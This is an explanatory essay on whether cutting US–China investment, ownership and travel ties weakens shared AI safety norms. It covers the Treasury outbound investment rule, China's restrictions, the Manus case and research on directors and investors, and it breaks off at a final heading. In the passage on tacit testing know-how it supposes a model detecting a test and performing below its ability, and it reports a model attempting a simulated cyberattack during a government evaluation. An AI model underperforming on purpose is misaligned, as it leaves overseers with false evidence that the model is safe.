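# Does cutting financial and corporate ties weaken shared AI safety norms between the United States and China?

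## Safety norms, company ties and the question of cause

Decoupling is the deliberate cutting of economic, corporate and scientific ties between two countries, by law, official pressure or company policy. In artificial intelligence it began well before 2023, and since that year the United States and China have each added restrictions on investment, ownership and the movement of researchers. Most of the argument over these measures concerns military and commercial advantage, and a smaller part concerns safety. Companies in both countries build models that could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and they take some precautions against that. If investors, researchers and shared projects spread those precautions between the two countries, cutting the ties may leave the two industries with weaker safety habits, or with habits that no longer match.

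The claim that cutting financial and corporate ties weakens shared safety norms is a claim about cause, which is hard to show. A Chinese company that once had American shareholders and also tests its models for dangerous abilities may have learned to test from those shareholders, from a published paper or from its own regulator, or it may have developed the practice independently.

### The companies and the distance between them

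OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead AI development in the United States. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared new models on work in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first in a group that included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. DeepSeek is China's best-known developer, followed closely by Alibaba (the e-commerce group behind the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, which makes GLM). Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange, according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models for the US government. The leading American companies keep their strongest models on their own servers, while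 the Chinese companies often release theirs as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

The gap between American and Chinese models looks smaller in benchmark scores than in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the benchmark gap at around 3 percent in the autumn of 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run China Daily. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes the gap as almost completely closed. But the research group Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's own researchers estimated in October that they were three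 to six months behind. They said the lag could grow to nine months if American companies fully shut off distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because on a test where every good model scores near the top, half a year of progress may be worth only a few points. Since the best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones, a dangerous ability that appears in one country is likely to appear in the other within a year or so, and the developers there will need a way to handle it.

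### Practices, norms and channels

A safety practice is something a developer does to reduce the risk from its AI, such as testing a model for hacking ability before release and holding back or restricting it if it does too well. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which the US government's CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, ran in July 2026. They had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack took 32 steps, roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack in one try out of ten, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

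A safety practice becomes a norm when developers expect it of one another and would criticise a company for dropping it. An opinion column in Jewish World Review complained that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any new model in the past year, according to a count by Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China. The columnist clearly treats reporting as an obligation, but is not a rival developer, and with half the companies not reporting, any norm that exists is weak. Developers can also accept a norm without consistently following it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes Chinese labs that acknowledged dangerous-capability testing but had not yet adopted it systematically.

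A norm is shared when developers in both countries hold each other to it. Zhipu joined the safety pledges that AI companies made around the Seoul summit in 2024. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a sign of continued private-sector engagement. It is among the clearest attempts on record to establish a shared norm, though signing does not show what the company did afterwards.

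A channel is any route by which a safety practice can pass from developers in one country to developers in the other. A researcher who leaves an American company's testing team for a job in Beijing is one example. An American investor on a Chinese board, a test that anyone can download, and an unofficial meeting of scientists could also be channels. Decoupling closes only some of these. The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since January 2025, bans some American investments in Chinese AI companies but does not restrict what Chinese engineers may read. Caixin's *AI Keeps China, U.S. From Decoupling Despite Trade Tensions, Insiders Say* (2025) reports a similar view from investors and scholars at a technology conference in Lisbon, who thought neither country could fully detach itself from the AI ecosystem the two share.

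### How a tie can act on safety

A tie can give a developer information, such as which tests exist, how to run them, or which safeguards failed elsewhere. This can happen even if neither side wants anything from the other, as long as one knows something useful and the other hears it.

A financial or corporate tie can also put pressure on a company when an owner or a peer asks for something. An investor might make the next round of money depend on a test for biological-weapons risk, or other signatories of a pledge might ask why a company has not published what it promised. For this to work, the person asking must care about safety, know enough to ask for the right thing, and have something to withhold, such as money, a vote or approval. The column in Jewish World Review calls on investors from both countries to push Chinese companies for better safety practice. This is a reasonable description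 of what investors could do, but the column gives no example of an investor who has done it.

A tie can also change incentives, because one side gains when the other does well. An American fund that owns part of a Chinese developer loses money if that developer has a disaster. A government whose companies earn money from the other country's industry has a little less reason to treat every advance there as a threat. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, make the argument about states. If Beijing comes to see American leadership in AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule, they write, it may take extreme competitive steps, including "cutting corners on safety", whereas reassurance would give Chinese leaders room for precautions. They discuss diplomacy and rhetoric, not shareholdings. Their argument may not apply to company ties, because a shareholder who profits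 from a developer's success may also want the next model released sooner.

Cutting ties can change the risk from AI without changing any shared norm. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses access to computing power overseas. A slower schedule might leave more time for testing, but a company that has fallen behind might also be tempted to skip the tests. Someone could therefore believe that decoupling weakens shared norms and still favour it because they think slower Chinese progress is worth more. People who argue about decoupling tend to confuse the question of whether it weakens norms with the question of whether it makes the world safer overall.

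### What a document can carry and what it cannot

Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can pass on in a document, a dataset or code. One example is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It is a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Most such frameworks come from AI companies themselves. Anyone in any country can download it without a shareholding or a visa. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of leading AI companies, cites the Chinese framework, which shows that codified knowledge also moves from China to the West.

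Tacit knowledge is unwritten know-how that people learn by working with those who have it. The skill of running a hazardous-capability test is mostly tacit. The report on Kimi K3 gives the length of the attack, the number of attempts and the limit on how much text the model could process. It also records that the testers switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to see their full ability, and that they ran only a selection of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. A careful reader could copy all of this. But if the next model stalls at step nine, it may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor tools or phrased the task badly, or it may have detected the test and performed below its ability. Telling these apart takes experience, and a team without it will probably record a low score and call the model safe.

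The difference matters because each kind of cut affects a different kind of knowledge. A ban on investment doesn't affect published frameworks, but limits on hiring, travel and joint work restrict the spread of know-how. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases his theory of how safety methods pass between rivals on this distinction between published knowledge and know-how. Some know-how can become easier to share. When someone automates a difficult test, part of the skill becomes code that can be passed on like any other file. But tests also become outdated. By the summer of 2026, four publicly released closed models had already completed the simulated attack used to test Kimi K3, so it could no longer single out a small group of exceptional models, and a developer that had learned only that test would soon need another.

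### Three questions for every channel

For any channel, whether a board seat or a scientific conference, it helps to ask three things:

1. Could it carry safety practice?
2. Did it?
3. Does something else carry the practice once the channel is cut?

A cut weakens a norm only where the answers are yes, yes and no.

A hypothetical case shows why all three are needed. An American fund owns a tenth of Lantern, a Chinese developer, and has a seat on its board. Lantern tests each new model to see whether it would help someone make a pathogen. Then a new rule forces the fund to sell its stake, and its director leaves the board. A year later, Lantern releases a model without running the test. The sale appears to have caused Lantern to drop it.

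The sale explains Lantern's lapse in testing only if the director could press for the test, did so, and nothing else kept it going after the sale. If the director only saw the quarterly accounts and had no say over releases, the board seat could not have brought a testing practice to Lantern. If the director could have raised the subject but never did, and Lantern's engineers copied the test from a public framework, the lapse has another cause, perhaps a shortage of chips or a rushed launch. If the director did bring in the test but a Chinese regulator had since made it compulsory, Lantern would have kept testing after the sale because it had to. Even if the sale does explain the lapse, it has weakened only one company's practice. The norm weakens when other developers stop expecting the test, and one sign of that would be that nobody complains about Lantern's release.

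Similar behaviour in two countries does not show that either influenced the other. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents, collected in April 2024, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The overlap might come from years of contact, or from competent people in each country studying the same technology. The effects of cutting a tie may also be delayed. A team still knows how to run its existing tests after a shareholder leaves, so there may be no visible harm until new models need new tests and nobody is available to explain them. The lack of a change in the first year is therefore weak evidence that the tie had no effect.

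### Where people disagree

Some writers argue that contact between the two countries spreads safety norms, so cutting it is dangerous. Brundage and Werner want the United States to compete hard with China while sharing lessons on safety where appropriate. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, sees frontier safety as common ground and recommends networks among experts on both sides. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, warns that divergence between the two countries could in time produce separate technical standards. These are mostly arguments for dialogue and joint technical work. They give much less support to the claim that ownership and investment spread safety norms, which is the claim that matters most for a rule on shareholdings.

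Others think the ties mostly spread capability. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic was urging tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The American part includes researchers who return to China, the same people who might bring testing skills home. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that safety help could also strengthen China as a competitor, because AI that is more reliable and easier to control is more useful to an army. The help could also encourage China to put systems that are safer but still unreliable to military use.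 Brundage and Werner acknowledge that safety and capability are "deeply intertwined" in practice, but they think a balance is possible. Much of the disagreement is about whether someone can teach a safety test without also teaching how to build a better model.

The remaining position is that safety practices spread between the two countries, or develop independently, regardless of financial and corporate ties. RAND raises a version of this as an objection to its own concern, saying that China's researchers are skilled enough to discover most of the same things eventually, so withholding insights may only delay them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations were becoming more like American and British ones and used shared methods. Werbach notes that China has been quicker than the United States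 to pass laws on AI. If this position is right, a ban on investment does little harm to safety, because safety practices come from public documents and domestic rules. The position is stronger for frameworks and published tests than for the know-how needed to run them. A researcher in Shanghai who reads every American paper may still never have watched an experienced team decide that a low score was wrong.

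## How the two governments cut investment, ownership and travel ties, and why

The US government mainly limits American investment in Chinese AI companies. The Chinese government limits American money entering the country and people, companies and technology leaving it. The American restrictions are easier to examine because the government has published them in full, while some of the Chinese ones are publicly known only from press reports.

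### Who must follow the American rule

President Joe Biden ordered an outbound investment programme in August 2023, and the Treasury's rule took effect on January 2, 2025. The rule puts duties on American investors, not on the Chinese companies that receive the money. AGORA's *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024) defines a "US person" as any US citizen or permanent resident, any company organised under American law (including its foreign branches), or anyone physically in the United States. US persons who control a foreign company, for example by holding more than half of the votes, must also report its reportable deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent banned ones.

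The rule covers investments in companies from mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau that work on certain kinds of chips, quantum technology or AI. A company headquartered elsewhere still counts as Chinese if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. The rule applies only if the investor knows, or has reason to know, that the company does this kind of work. An investor who deliberately avoided asking can still break the rule.

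Treasury's first fine shows that these duties cover even small investments made through a Chinese fund, if an American company controls it. According to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots, in April 2025. Amidi failed to report the investment, and Treasury fined it more than twice the amount invested. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) dates the fine to July 2026, three months before Treasury announced it. Amidi is also the parent of the organisation behind Plug and Play Tech Center, a start-up accelerator. Accelerators give young companies advice and introductions as well as money, so Amidi's tie to Noematrix could have included those too.

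### Which AI investments it bans

The rule bans investment in the AI work that Treasury considers most dangerous and requires investors to report some of the rest. Treasury does not review deals case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Investors work out for themselves which category a deal falls into, and they have 30 days after completing a reportable deal to notify Treasury. Treasury therefore has no routine chance to attach conditions to deals, including conditions about safety.

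The category depends on the intended use of the company's AI and how much computation went into training it. The last column shows a stricter version that Treasury proposed in October 2026.

| The Chinese company develops an AI system that... | Rule since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| it intends for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Ban | Ban |
| took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Ban | Ban |
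| took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, mainly on biological sequence data | Ban | Ban |
| took more than 10²³ operations to train | Report | Ban |
| it intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control | Report | Ban |
| fits none of these descriptions | No duty | Ban |

Under the current rule, a deal that would otherwise only have to be reported is banned if the company is on certain US blacklists. One is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

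The computing threshold for a ban is about three times the estimated computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion units of training text. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per active parameter for each unit of text, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. If V3 had been DeepSeek's largest model, and nothing about its intended use or the blacklists had put the investment in a different category, an American could have bought a stake in the company after the rule took effect and would only have had to report it.

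### What stays open, and what happens to board seats

The largest exemption is for publicly traded securities. Americans may buy a Chinese AI company's shares on a stock exchange in any country, or hold them through index funds and mutual funds. Z.ai's listing in January 2026 therefore let Americans invest in the company in a way they can't with a private developer. Americans may also put up to $2 million into a larger investment fund as passive partners, or more if the fund agrees by contract not to use their money for covered deals.

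The rule lets investors keep what they owned before it took effect and pay in money they had already committed by contract. Treasury can force a sale only of banned investments made after the rule took effect. In the hypothetical case of Lantern, the Chinese developer with an American fund as a shareholder, the real rule would have worked more slowly than the forced sale in the example. The fund could have kept the tenth of the company it bought before 2025, and its director could have stayed on the board. But if Lantern's models were large enough for a ban, the fund could not have joined later funding rounds, so its share would have shrunk as others invested. It might then have lost its board seat some years later, which would make the effect on testing hard to date.

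The effect of board rights under the rule depends on the type of investment. Buying shares in a private company that does covered work is a covered deal with or without a board seat. An ordinary loan is not, but it becomes one if the lender gets a share of profits or a right to appoint directors. Listed shares lose their exemption if the buyer gets more than the standard protections for small shareholders. Egan, Leiter and colleagues explain in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* that in December 2025 Treasury allowed these buyers a right to nominate a director if all shareholders of similar size have it, but not a right to appoint one.

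A separate restriction bars Americans who are directors or executives of foreign companies from approving or directing an investment that would be illegal for an American to make. They can keep their jobs if they recuse themselves, which means making no recommendation on the deal, not handling its documents and staying out of the negotiations. The restriction applies to investment decisions, and the rule does not prohibit an American director of a Chinese developer from asking whether a model has passed its safety tests.

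The rule also does not ban management help on its own, because every type of deal it covers involves a financial interest, a joint venture or a new business operation. An American who advises a Chinese developer for free has made no covered investment, although export-control law may still restrict technical help. The rule exempts shares that employees receive as pay, so it does not stop an American safety tester from taking a job in Beijing with stock options.

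These exemptions let index funds keep owning shares in Chinese AI companies, but such funds have little reason to ask about biological-weapons tests and little power if they do. The rule most restricts early investors with board seats, who are far better placed to ask. If American ownership brought any influence over safety, the ownership that remains probably brings less.

An investor could in theory argue for an exemption on safety grounds. The Treasury Secretary may exempt a deal that is in the national interest and may attach binding conditions, which could presumably include a testing requirement. The rule lists supply chains, defence production, American technological leadership and national security as considerations for this decision. It does not list AI safety, although the list is open-ended.

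### The COINS Act and the rule still to come

Until December 2025 the programme was based on a presidential order. Congress then wrote it into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which President Donald Trump signed on December 18 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries it covers, and hypersonic systems and supercomputing to the technologies. It also covers foreign companies under Chinese "direction or control", even if Chinese owners hold less than half of them. One provision will require Americans to sell their interests in companies on an existing Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial firms.

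Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that the old outbound investment rule stays in force until Treasury replaces it, which it must do by March 13, 2027. Egan and colleagues expected the Act largely to write the existing programme into law, but Treasury's proposal of October 22, 2026 went considerably further.

The proposal would ban investment in private Chinese companies that develop any AI system. Stan (2026), in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, reports that investors could no longer make such deals and simply report them. She also reports that the draft calls AI "super intelligence" because Trump renamed it by executive order in September. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the blanket ban to the pace of AI development,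 which has made it hard to identify advanced models with any single measure. The draft definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, robots and self-driving cars.

Treasury's proposed rule would leave some investment ties in place. It would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). It would also not be retroactive, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (Wiley, a law firm, 2026). As of early December 2026, Treasury had not issued the final rule and was accepting public comments until December 7.

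If Treasury adopts the ban, it will also lose the information it gets from investors' reports. It received approximately 100 reports of investments in chips and AI in the programme's first 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Each report must give the investor's ownership share, voting rights and board seats in the company. These confidential filings are probably the best record of how much influence Americans still acquire over Chinese AI developers. Even if published, they would not show whether an investor ever asked for a safety test, because the form has no question about it.

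### China's restrictions on money, people and technology

China has also acted against American investment, though less openly. In April 2026 the press reported that officials had told the model developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, as well as TikTok's owner ByteDance, to refuse American money unless the government approved it. In May the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, denied this. Both accounts could be partly true if officials gave informal advice but issued no order. Even a false report might have some effect, since a founder who depends on official goodwill may turn down an American investor to be safe.

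The reported Chinese instruction would let officials approve deals one at a time, so Beijing could keep an investor it found useful. Treasury's proposed rule would ban an American fund from the same deal unless it received a national-interest exemption. If both were in force, the fund would need an exemption from Washington and permission from Beijing to take a new private stake in a large Chinese developer.

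According to other reports, some Chinese AI staff need official approval before they travel abroad. This requirement may matter more for safety than the financial limits, because tacit knowledge spreads mainly between people who work together. If approval is slow or uncertain, companies may stop sending staff abroad.

China then turned to what its companies take abroad. Its regulations of July 2026 govern investment in other countries by Chinese companies and investors. On October 16 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Until the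 final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so it should do little to stop published safety frameworks and tests from leaving China. It is more likely to hinder joint work on unreleased systems. A Chinese developer might need a licence before a foreign institute could test a restricted model on the institute's own computers, and the developer could find it easier to skip the test.

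### Manus

Manus, a start-up founded in China, ran into both governments' restrictions within about a year. It became known in March 2025 for an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and travel planning. The agent ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen that Manus had adapted. In spring 2025, the Californian venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, according to press reports.

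Treasury looked into the deal but, according to Rhodium Group, struggled to justify its review after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore. The rule also counts a company that builds on someone else's model as developing AI only if it does something like redesigning or substantially modifying that model, and lawyers could argue about whether Manus did. Even if it did, the investment had to be reported only if the system passed the computing threshold or had one of the listed uses.

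Meta agreed to buy Manus at the end of December 2025, for more than $2 billion according to press reports. The purchase might have solved the problem for the US government, since an American company would own the technology. The Chinese government objected to a team and product developed in China passing into American ownership by way of Singapore. Its commerce ministry opened a review in January 2026, and the government later ordered the companies to undo the purchase. Meta and Manus separated, and Manus now has new owners.

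Treasury's proposal would define AI to include agent software like Manus's. It would also consider where a company does most of its business and whether a Chinese person can direct its management. Rhodium Group thinks these tests are likely meant to prevent another case like Manus. A start-up with Chinese founders could then move to Singapore and still be off limits to American investors, while Beijing might still treat its technology as Chinese.

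Meta's purchase of Manus could have influenced the start-up's safety practice more than Benchmark's stake. A venture capital firm can ask a company to test its product, but a parent company can make the test a condition of release. Meta had published its own frontier safety framework in early 2025 and could have applied parts of it to Manus. The separation ended that possibility within months, so the case gives no evidence that ownership improved Manus's safety practice. It shows that a government can cut a tie even after a deal has closed, when the companies may already be working together.

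### Cuts that companies make themselves

Companies can also cut ties without a government order. Anthropic already refused to sell its services in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic's reasons are mostly about security. It says that Chinese law can compel companies to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that customers could use Claude for distillation, which means training other models on its outputs.

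A customer relationship can affect safety fairly directly, even though the customer has no vote or board seat. A company that builds a product on Claude has to accept Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic's safeguards apply to the requests its users send. After the ban, a Chinese-owned company in Singapore has to switch to another supplier or run an open-weight model itself. If it does the latter, it can decide whether to keep that model's safeguards. Anthropic can no longer require safeguards or see what the product does. A company that uses a safe model does not necessarily learn how to make one safe, so the ban may reduce protection more than it reduces the spread of safety knowledge.

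### The security case for cutting ties

A Chinese AI company can strengthen China's military even if its own plans are entirely peaceful. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) bases its case on this point. Private companies now develop much of the technology behind future weapons, surveillance and codebreaking, and the risk is greatest where a government can compel them to pass it to the military. An American investor cannot protect against that with a contract, because the company may be unable to refuse the government.

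AI makes the problem worse because one model can serve many purposes. The same system that helps an engineer repair software can help an attacker break into a network, as the joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 illustrated. A ban limited to military AI would therefore miss many of the models that matter to the military. An investor's help is also hard to take back, because after the investor sells its shares, the company keeps the managers it hired through the investor's contacts and everything they have taught their colleagues. If there is a serious chance that the two countries will go to war, it seems reasonable to give up some profit, and even some influence, to avoid strengthening the other side.

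This argument holds only if American money provides something that other money does not. China might replace the dollars alone fairly easily, because it has wealthy investors and a government willing to fund AI. Treasury says American investors also bring "intangible benefits", such as higher standing, managerial assistance, access to investment and talent networks, access to markets and easier access to further funding. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank in Washington, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can".

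Critics can reply that other foreign investors offer the same help. The Congressional Research Service reports that some American business groups support a narrow programme but worry that firms from other countries could take any business Americans lose in China. If a European fund replaces an American one and brings equally good contacts, the Chinese company loses little, but the US government knows less about the company. To address this, the COINS Act directs the government to press other countries for similar controls. How much the rule slows Chinese AI will depend partly on whether those countries agree.

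If American investors pass on managerial skill to Chinese companies and introduce them to talented people, as Treasury argues, they could pass on safety practice in the same way. An investor who helps a start-up organise its product launches could suggest testing for dangerous abilities before each one, and an investor with good contacts in California could introduce the start-up to someone who has run such tests.

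But this shows only that investors could have passed on safety practices. Treasury's list describes what "often" comes with American investment in general, and none of the benefits on it is specific to safety. Most of them also come without special effort. A famous investor raises a company's standing just by being a shareholder, and any investor wants to help with sales and later funding because that makes its own stake more valuable. A safety test, by contrast, can delay a launch and cost money. If a venture capitalist helps a Chinese start-up hire a head of sales, that is the kind of help Treasury worries about, but the company may still release its next model without safety testing.

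## What investors and directors pass on to a company

Economists have studied whether directors and shareholders carry business practices from one country to another, mostly using data on ordinary listed companies. None of this research is about AI safety, but it is useful here because directors and owners influence an AI developer much as they influence a steelmaker, and because these studies separate cause from coincidence better than anything yet written about investors in AI.

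### Directors with foreign experience

The closest evidence comes from China. *The Brain Gain of Corporate Boards* (Giannetti, Liao and Yu, 2013) examines what happened when listed Chinese companies appointed directors with foreign experience. Companies that are already doing well probably find it easier to recruit such directors, so simply comparing companies with and without them would be misleading. Giannetti, Liao and Yu instead used the fact that Chinese provinces introduced incentives at different times for highly skilled emigrants to come home. Companies in a province with a new policy became more likely to have a director with foreign experience than similar companies elsewhere, for a reason that had little to do with how well any one of them was run.

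After companies hired these directors, their market value, productivity and profits rose. Their corporate governance improved, and they became more likely to export, to buy companies abroad and to raise money there. Liao, Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transporting Transparency*, also used a natural experiment in China and found that directors with foreign experience made companies more transparent. Transparency is more relevant to AI safety than higher profits are, because publishing the results of a dangerous-capability test, like other disclosure, can embarrass a company and mostly helps outsiders.

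The provincial policies may have brought home engineers and managers as well as directors, and they could have caused some of the improvement. The directors were mostly Chinese returnees, which is a bigger problem for the argument about decoupling. They did not need a foreign shareholder to put them on the board, and a ban on American investment would not remove them. Some Chinese AI staff reportedly need approval before they travel, which could do more damage than such a ban in the long run because fewer future directors would gain foreign experience.

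Directors can pass on only what they know. Someone who has spent ten years at an American bank can explain how a proper audit committee works. Directors could bring a test for biological-weapons risk to a developer in Beijing only if they had worked somewhere that ran one, or at least knew whom to call.

### Directors who sit on several boards

A practice can also spread when one person sits on two boards. In 1991, the sociologist Gerald Davis reported that large American companies in the 1980s were more likely to adopt a "poison pill", a defence that makes a hostile takeover very expensive, if they shared directors with companies that already had one. In 2009, John Bizjak, Michael Lemmon and Ryan Whitby found the same pattern for a much less respectable practice, backdating stock options, in which a company pretends it granted options on an earlier day when its shares were cheaper.

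Similar companies may choose similar directors, which would produce some of this pattern even if directors passed nothing on. Both studies covered American boards, so they don't show whether practices spread between countries. They do suggest that contact between boards can spread bad practices as well as good ones. The poison pill protected managers from losing their jobs, and backdating made executives richer. A director who had watched another AI company skip its safety tests without consequences could pass that practice on too.

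### Foreign shareholders

The best evidence on owners is *Do Institutional Investors Drive Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2018), which covers 3,277 companies in 41 countries outside the United States between 2004 and 2013. Companies in which institutional investors, such as pension funds and mutual funds, held more of the shares had better ratings for environmental and social performance.

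This could just mean that such funds like to buy responsible companies. To test this, Dyck and his co-authors looked for moments when investors suddenly learned that good ratings were worth money. One was the 2008 financial crisis, when highly rated companies proved more resilient. According to a summary by Bocconi University, companies with more institutional ownership then pushed harder to improve. The crisis affected all the companies at about the same time, so it is hard to argue that the difference arose because funds had picked the right companies in advance.

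Only investors based in countries where people care a lot about environmental and social issues improved the companies they owned. According to Bocconi's summary, the improvement came from European investors specifically, and the finding casts doubt on rules that deter foreign ownership. This is good evidence that owners can pass a norm on to companies abroad if they already hold it at home. It is much weaker evidence that American owners, whom the outbound investment rule restricts, can do the same.

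American venture investors disagree about AI safety. In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a manifesto that listed "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considers enemies of progress. The next month General Catalyst, another large American firm, joined other investors in signing voluntary commitments on responsible AI. If owners pass on the norms of their own circle, a Chinese start-up might have received quite different advice from these two firms, and an investor's nationality would be a poor guide to the advice it gave.

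Dyck and his co-authors studied investors in listed companies, a kind of ownership that the American rule still allows. Index funds with tiny stakes may be too passive to matter, but the results suggest that large institutions can influence listed companies on subjects other than profit. This has some relevance to China because two Chinese model developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026. Tng and George (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, put the money raised at about $559 million for Z.ai and $619 million for MiniMax. A European pension fund could buy their shares and ask about safety testing. But the fund would need to care about the answer, and AI safety does not yet have anything like the environmental ratings that such funds use to compare companies.

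### How much American money went into Chinese AI

Between 2015 and 2021, 167 American investors took part in 401 (17 percent) of the 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies recorded in Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding. The funding rounds they joined raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, or 37 percent of all the money that Chinese AI companies raised in those years.

The $40.2 billion is the total size of the funding rounds in which at least one American investor took part, and the American share of it is unknown. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, all $100 million counts. The figure is often misread, and KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* describes it as money that American investors put into Chinese AI. CNAS, a Washington think tank, published a later tally in *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment*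 (2023), which covers 243 American investors, 474 companies and 760 deals between 2015 and 2023. Its total is $40.29 billion, almost the same as the earlier figure, although it includes nearly twice as many deals. The two counts probably used different data or methods, and the number of deals is a safer guide than the dollar total.

These counts don't show how many deals came with a board seat, and nobody has published the number of American directors. About 91 percent of the deals between 2015 and 2021 were venture capital investments, many of them in very young companies. The investor that leads a venture capital round often gets a seat, while those who join with smaller amounts usually don't, so the number of American directors was probably well below the number of American investments.

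An investment firm might have had an American name, but the director it appointed to a company's board might not have been American. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *The CCP's Investors* (2024) examined five venture firms with investments in China, including Sequoia Capital. Sequoia had by then split off its Chinese arm, now the independent firm HongShan. Chief Investment Officer's *US Venture Capital Firms' China Investments Scrutinized by Congress* reports that American investors were still the largest source of that arm's capital in 2023. An American university endowment could thus own part of a Chinese AI company, and share in its profits, through a fund whose partners lived and worked in China. Any advice to the company came from those partners.

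This helps to explain why estimates of the foreign role differ so much. Tng and George use data from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, and find that deals with a foreign investor of any nationality made up only 9 to 10 percent of the value of Chinese AI deals at their peak between 2018 and 2021. The figure from Crunchbase is 37 percent, even though it counts only deals with an American investor. The two databases may differ in which companies they class as AI companies, or in whether they class the Chinese arm of an American firm as foreign. The second possibility is more relevant here, because a partner in Beijing who has never worked with a safety team in California is unlikely to pass on much of that team's approach to a Chinese company.

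### The money left before there was much to pass on

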